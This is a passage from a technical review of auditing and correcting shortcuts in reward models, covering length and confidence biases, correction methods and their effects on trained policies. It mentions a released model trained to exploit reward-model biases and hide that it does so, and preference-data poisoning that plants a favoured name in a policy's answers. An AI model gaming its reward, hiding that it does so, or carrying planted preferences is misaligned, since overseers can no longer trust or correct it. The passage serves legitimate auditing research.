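Other methods summarise a whole reward model without editing any responses. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to write a grading rubric that makes a judge model agree with the reward model. For ratings from ordinary users, the best rubrics put usable output ahead of accuracy and rewarded answers that accepted the user's premise. With these rubrics, the judge agreed with the reward model about 76 per cent of the time. For ratings from experts on OpenAI's policies, the best rubrics penalised invented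 details and long menus of options. A rubric can predict a reward model's scores without reflecting how the model produces them, so the preferences it describes still need testing.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. The model computes

reward = Σ wᵢ · zᵢ

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ its weight. An auditor can read off each feature's contribution and change a preference by changing its weight. The contributions are exact, but the names are not, because GPT-4o writes them after reading examples of texts that activate each feature.

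### From the reward model to the policy

Reber et al. and Sodhi et al. caution that nobody knows how far such findings predict the behaviour of a trained policy. The reward model may favour a feature that the policy rarely produces, or the policy may find a more strongly favoured one that the auditor did not test. Supporting the third claim requires training at least two policies that differ only in the suspected cause. Blank et al. did this by swapping the chosen and rejected labels, and Kim and Kim did it by attaching refusal statements to particular words.

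*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a way to compare two sources of labels by training the policy on the same pairs, once with labels from a rule-based system and once with labels from a judge model. Any consistent difference between the policies must come from the labels. The comparison includes only pairs for which both sources give a preference. The rule-based system helped to select these pairs, so the result may not hold for pairs that the judge would have selected.

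Auditors can also practise on a model whose faults they already know. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a model trained to exploit reward-model biases and to hide that it does so.

Some patterns are planted deliberately. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-Venom* that adding planted pairs equal to 1 to 5 per cent of a preference dataset could make a policy mention a chosen company or group favourably in most of its answers. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not change, so it would not reveal the planting. An auditor could find the planted name by counting how often each name appears in preferred and rejected responses, since the planted name wins unusually often, or by comparing how often the policy uses each name before and after training. An autoencoder with 32 features could easily miss such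 a rare pattern, and editing responses would reveal it only if the auditor already suspected the name.

### A worked audit of 10,000 pairs

In this invented example, a company has 10,000 preference pairs with human labels. A sparse autoencoder produces 20 features with reliable descriptions, one of which is "ends with an offer of further help".

**Counting.** A program finds 2,400 pairs in which only one response ends with such an offer. That response won 1,440 times, or 60 per cent. If offers were unrelated to the label, the expected rate would be 50 per cent, with a standard error of about 1 point, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The auditors do not yet know whether the offers themselves explain the higher win rate.

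**Controlling for length.** The response with the offer was longer in 1,800 of these pairs and won 65 per cent of them. It was shorter in the other 600 and won 45 per cent. In the remaining 7,600 pairs, the longer response won 60 per cent. A regression on all 10,000 pairs gives weights of 0.41 for being longer and 0.21 for the offer. At equal length, the response with the offer should win σ(0.21), or 55 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 53 to 57. Length accounted for about half of the apparent advantage. The rest remains significant after correcting for testing 20 features, but it could come from something that accompanies offers, such as a friendlier tone.

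**Editing.** The auditors train a reward model on the pairs and use it to score 600 responses to new prompts. The 150 responses that end with an offer score 0.70 points higher on average than the rest. The auditors then have a language model add or remove the offer in each response, and then reverse the change in a second rewrite. The first rewrite also tidies the prose, which raises the reward by 0.20 points, while the second makes no further improvement to the prose. The table shows the estimated effect of an offer.

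| Comparison | Responses with an offer | Responses without | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and first rewrite | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| First and second rewrite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The double-rewrite estimate has an interval from 0.22 to 0.38, which excludes zero, so the reward model responds to the offer itself or to something that the rewriter adds and removes with it. The estimate is higher than the regression weight of 0.21, but their intervals overlap, so the auditors cannot conclude that the model exaggerates the pattern in the data.

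**Asking people.** Annotators compare two rewritten versions of each of 200 responses, which differ only in whether they include the offer. They choose the version with the offer 96 times (48 per cent), while the reward model chooses it 124 times (62 per cent). People show no clear preference for the offer, so the reward model's preference looks like a shortcut.

**Training two policies.** The starting policy ends 20 per cent of its responses with an offer. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of an offer by exp(0.30/0.1), about 20, which would raise the share to 83 per cent. To test this prediction, the auditors train a policy and find offers in 640 of 1,000 responses. They then delete the closing offers from all 10,000 pairs, keep the labels, and train a new reward model and policy in the same way. This policy makes an offer in 230 of 1,000 responses. Repeating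 both runs with different random seeds changes the shares by no more than 3 points. The offers in the training data therefore caused most of the increase.

To check for harm, annotators compare the two policies' answers to 500 prompts. They prefer the first policy's answers 49 per cent of the time, with an interval from 45 to 53. The audit has found a shortcut and traced its effect on the policy, but the only drawback it can show is an extra sentence at the end of many answers.

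## What happens when one shortcut is removed

The auditors in that example removed a shortcut by editing the preference data. Developers can also change how the reward model trains on the data, correct its internal activations, or correct the last step, which turns those activations into a score. All four kinds of method have improved reward models' test results, but these tests don't show whether a policy trained with the corrected reward model will exploit another shortcut instead.

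### Adding pairs to the data

RRM, a data augmentation method from 2024, adds mismatched pairs, in which a response written for the prompt beats one written for a different prompt. For example, a long answer about exercise that won its original comparison may appear under a question about tax and lose to a short answer about tax. Singhal and colleagues tried similar pairs against length bias. Mismatched pairs work against any feature that makes a response look good regardless of the prompt, so the developer doesn't need to list such features in advance.

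Lamparth and colleagues point out that RRM's theoretical guarantee assumes, among other things, that a response written for another prompt should always lose. This assumption is usually reasonable, but a standard refusal written for one harmful request could suit another equally well.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used RRM's procedure to further train five existing reward models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 5 percentage points on each of three bias tests.

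### Giving some pairs less weight

A long, well-formatted chosen response does no harm if the reward model would also prefer it without the length and formatting. DynaCF therefore checks during training which pairs the reward model ranks by their surface features, and learns less from those pairs. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, used fixed rules to make neutral versions of each chosen response, with plainer formatting, wording or tone. Let m be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and mₖ its lead after edit k. The pair's sensitivity and weight are

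s = average of |m − mₖ| + μ · (share of edits that make the lead negative)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

μ sets how much a pair counts when an edit reverses its preference. If one edit reduces the preferred response's lead from 2.0 to 1.6, s is 0.4 and the pair's loss gets a weight of 0.6. If the edit makes the rejected response win by 0.1, the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes hard pairs in which the worse response has the more appealing length or formatting. DynaCF raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent, which is only the level of guessing, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed on easy pairs, in which the better response also has the more appealing style, which is good evidence that the models had not simply begun to penalise appealing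 formatting.

The weights have to be recalculated as the model learns. With no weights, the smaller model's overall accuracy was 69.0 per cent. It fell to 66.4 per cent when the researchers calculated the weights once before training, and rose to 73.1 per cent when they recalculated them throughout training. Weights calculated before the model has learned any preferences cannot account for the shortcuts it will use later. The researchers did not train a policy with these reward models.

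### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models after training. They recorded the activations just before the final score for examples with a feature, such as wordy answers, and for matching examples without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The correction removes the part of each activation vector h that lies along this direction:

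corrected h = h − (p · h) p

If the model computes its reward as w · h + b, the correction lowers the reward by (p · h)(w · p). It therefore also removes any useful information along p.

The researchers tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa.

| Feature | Behaviour before correction | Result of the linear correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured wordy answers, and several newer ones penalised them | Smaller bias in both directions |
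| Expressed uncertainty | All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge | Smaller bias in all five |
| Answer order | Results varied by 2 to 28 per cent with the position of the correct answer | Smaller bias in three of the five |
| Agreement with the user | The models accepted 24 to 63 per cent of users' wrong answers | Less false agreement only with less correct agreement or other costs |
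| Style of a particular language model | Rewards were weakly correlated with each style | Classed as resistant to linear correction |

The test of length used correct solutions to school math problems, averaging 171 words, and wordier versions averaging 477. A reward model should prefer either version to a wrong solution equally often. In the test of uncertainty, opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. The test of agreement used only questions whose answers the reward model ranked correctly when the user suggested no answer, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the false agreement.

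The researchers measured model-specific style by calculating how probable each response was under one language model compared with a panel of others. The average correlation between this measure and the reward was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A reward model may therefore favour a policy that already writes in a familiar style. The researchers consider this hard to correct because style is mixed with content and its effect depends on the prompt.

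The same correction can help one reward model and damage another. Fein and colleagues added a confidence rating of "low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the rating each reward model scored highest correlated with correctness. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, whose preference for confidence had evidently contained useful information. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

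The length correction reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1 per cent on RewardBench 2 to 69.3 per cent. The researchers counted any loss below 5 points as acceptable, which is a generous limit because only about 5 points separated the top five models on that leaderboard.

### Choosing corrections for each dataset

BiasReducer corrects the final layer's weights w instead of the activations. For an attribute with direction C, it uses

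new w = w − λ · [(w · C) / (C · C)] · C

With λ = 1, this gives the same scores as removing C from the activations, apart from a tiny constant that the method adds for numerical stability. The main difference lies in how BiasReducer chooses its corrections:

1. It learns to detect named attributes, such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, from ordinary preference pairs and controlled rewrites. The covariance between each detector's output and the activations gives C.
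2. For each attribute, it picks the λ that changes rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs below a set limit.
3. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly rewards vary with them and by how much each correction would change the rewards. It then applies the highest-ranked corrections.

The third step doesn't require anyone to label the new responses. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for five reward models. Arena-StyleConflict consists of human votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer.

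| Test | Original | Further training with RRM | One correction | Several corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The gains in the first two rows could come from a reward model that ignores style or from one that penalises it, because style favours the wrong answer in these pairs. The policy experiments are more informative. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. With the original reward model, Qwen3-4B's average response grew from 274 to 331 words. With the corrected one, the average was 285 words, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses as better (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and less sycophantic. The corrected reward model also made a small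 Llama model's responses shorter and less sycophantic, with nearly the same quality.

These comparisons left out confidence and factual accuracy, the two qualities that changed for the worse when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues studied single-axis mitigation, a correction aimed at one feature. To define it, they take a fixed set of responses and find the weighted sum of listed features that best approximates the reward. The weight gᵢ measures how much the reward depends on feature φᵢ in that set. Any change that brings gᵢ closer to zero counts as a single-axis mitigation, and the simplest one is

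corrected reward = r(x, y) − gᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

The outcome of removing a shortcut depends on the policies that result from the original and corrected rewards. The comparison between them covers their average true reward, meaning the quality developers want, and their average use of every other feature considered spurious.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
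|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effective change | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The choice of responses for estimating gᵢ can also change the outcome. For instance, a length correction based on human-labelled data may affect sycophancy differently from one based on a judge model's labels.

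The right-hand column includes decreases as well as increases, so under these definitions a length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic would count as contaminated, although most developers would welcome both changes. Substitution in the ordinary sense requires the other spurious feature to increase.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They used GRPO with a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

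training reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

The experiment used four policies, trained with different random seeds, for each of three penalty strengths. It used MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, for which the model writes its own answer and states how likely that answer is to be correct.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
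|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the strongest penalty, the policy got far more trivia questions wrong while becoming slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty caused none of this damage, so the penalty must be responsible. Neither MMLU nor a test of reward accuracy on fixed pairs would have shown the decline.

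The explanation is less certain. Reward models tend to favour confident wording, and a length penalty discourages the qualifications that make an answer longer. Lamparth and colleagues therefore conclude that confidence replaced length as a source of reward for the policy, but they did not directly test whether its reward had come to depend more on confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. Overcorrection could therefore explain much of the harm, and the rise in confidence could be a small side effect.

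The strength of the penalty also matters. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 brought them slightly below their original length. At that strength, the 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 47 to 57 per cent, which overlaps the range without a penalty. Accuracy clearly fell at λ = 8, which made responses much shorter than before training. The experiment is strong evidence that pressure for brevity can reduce accuracy without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence that cancelling a length bias would do so without shortening responses further.

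### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

A reward model's test score depends on the responses in the test set and the rewards it assigns them. Its effect on a policy also depends on the model that training starts from, because the best policy multiplies that model's probabilities by exp(r/β). The same correction can therefore affect two starting models differently.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length. Each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the three are uncorrelated in the test set.

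In a starting model's responses, however, length may be correlated with the other features. Rewarding length then also shifts each of them by its correlation with length, divided by β. Removing length from the reward reverses those shifts:

change in confidence = − corr(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = − corr(length, quality) / β

With β = 1, four starting models give four different outcomes:

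| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set and the original, corrected and true rewards are the same in every row, so any score calculated from them is also the same, even though the outcomes differ. Adding features or test responses would not help, because the score would still not depend on the starting model.

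The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and the second spurious feature, so that feature becomes less common after the correction. The proof works with either sign, and the negative values in the table show the more worrying case, in which the feature becomes more common.

Tests based on rankings also can't detect changes in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the reward model still ranks all responses in the same order, so its accuracy stays the same. But the policy behaves as if β had doubled, so it changes less during training.

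To distinguish the outcomes, developers have to produce responses with each reward and compare the two sets. They can train one policy on each reward, or approximate training with best-of-N selection, in which they keep the response that the reward model scores highest out of N. They then measure the true reward and every listed spurious feature in both sets. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a starting model from another family.

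The proof that these measurements are sufficient follows almost directly from the definitions, because the measurements are the quantities that define the outcomes. The practical problem is measuring the true reward, which developers usually lack for open-ended questions.

The impossibility result does not hold when the test responses come from the starting model and β is known. Developers can then weight each response by exp(r/β) and estimate the effect without training. This works poorly when training would favour responses that the starting model rarely produces.

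The proof also doesn't show how often fixed tests mislead. In a study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and measured how well policies did with each. Policy performance correlated with the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, at 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Fixed tests are therefore useful for screening reward models, even though they can't establish that a particular correction succeeded.

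### Two corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections on five reward models. One was Fein and colleagues' linear correction. The other, a calibration method from 2025, fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all responses and subtracts it from the scores. For every prompt, each reward model chose from 64 responses by a small Llama model.

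Across all prompts on AlpacaEval, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation grew slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The overall correlation includes differences between prompts, such as difficult questions having both longer answers and different rewards. Calibration can therefore lower the overall correlation without reducing the length preference that affects selection.

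The calibration lowered the quality of selected responses for two reward models and raised it for two others, as measured by AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, with all changes below 2 points. On school math problems, the accuracy of one reward model's selections fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. The linear correction brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models and improved the win rate for four, but the fifth won 46.2 per cent of comparisons with its uncorrected version.

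This experiment shows that a correction can pass a common check and still fail. It doesn't demonstrate substitution, because the researchers did not measure other spurious features. Developers could have found the flaw in the calibration without training a policy, by calculating the correlation within prompts.

### Missing measurements in published work

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to establish successful mitigation under the review's definitions. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although in two of these the decline appeared only in new tests. Another 12 showed that a trained policy or selected responses had improved, but did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure how the true reward changed after optimisation.

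The review does not show that these methods failed, and many of the 12 may have worked well. A clear quality improvement is often what a developer needs most. But none of the 30 measured how a correction changed a policy's confidence, even though length and confidence are related. BiasReducer's policy experiments come closer to the proposed standard because they cover quality, length and sycophancy together.

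Features are often correlated in ways that are hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage this form of flattery. In the GRPO experiment, however, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave in to objections.

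### How far the argument reaches

The training experiment used one policy of 3 billion parameters, one reward model and one set of prompts. A larger model might keep its factual accuracy when it shortens its answers, or raise its reward in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate study that used a similar penalty with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models' quality still declined late in training, which the researchers attributed to excessive refusals. That supports the general concern, but the study gave only examples of refusals and did not compare how often the models refused with and without the penalty.

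The theory also simplifies training. It compares policies that have reached the exact optimum, whereas real training stops earlier. It measures changes in averages, so it would miss a correction that made a policy overconfident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones. And it classifies each feature as either spurious or relevant, although length can be both. If confidence sometimes reflects real knowledge, it may count as relevant under these definitions, and an increase in it may not count as substitution.

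The length experiment avoids part of this problem by treating factual accuracy as the true reward and confidence as spurious. This is reasonable for trivia questions, but the experiment did not measure whether readers preferred the shorter answers on the ordinary prompts used in training. A policy could lose accuracy on trivia and still become more useful for other tasks.

Tracking length, confidence and sycophancy would have revealed the changes in this experiment, but a policy can also exploit features that nobody thought to track. For example, Wang and colleagues found through an automated search that this reward model favoured triple spaces. Developers can run such a search on the corrected reward model, then measure the features it finds in the new policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that even this can rule out substitution only among the measured features.

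A good measure of the true reward protects more broadly because it can reveal harm even when nobody knows which feature caused it. The TriviaQA result would have been a warning even if nobody had measured confidence. But if the measure is another judge model, it may share the reward model's biases and rate the new shortcut as an improvement.
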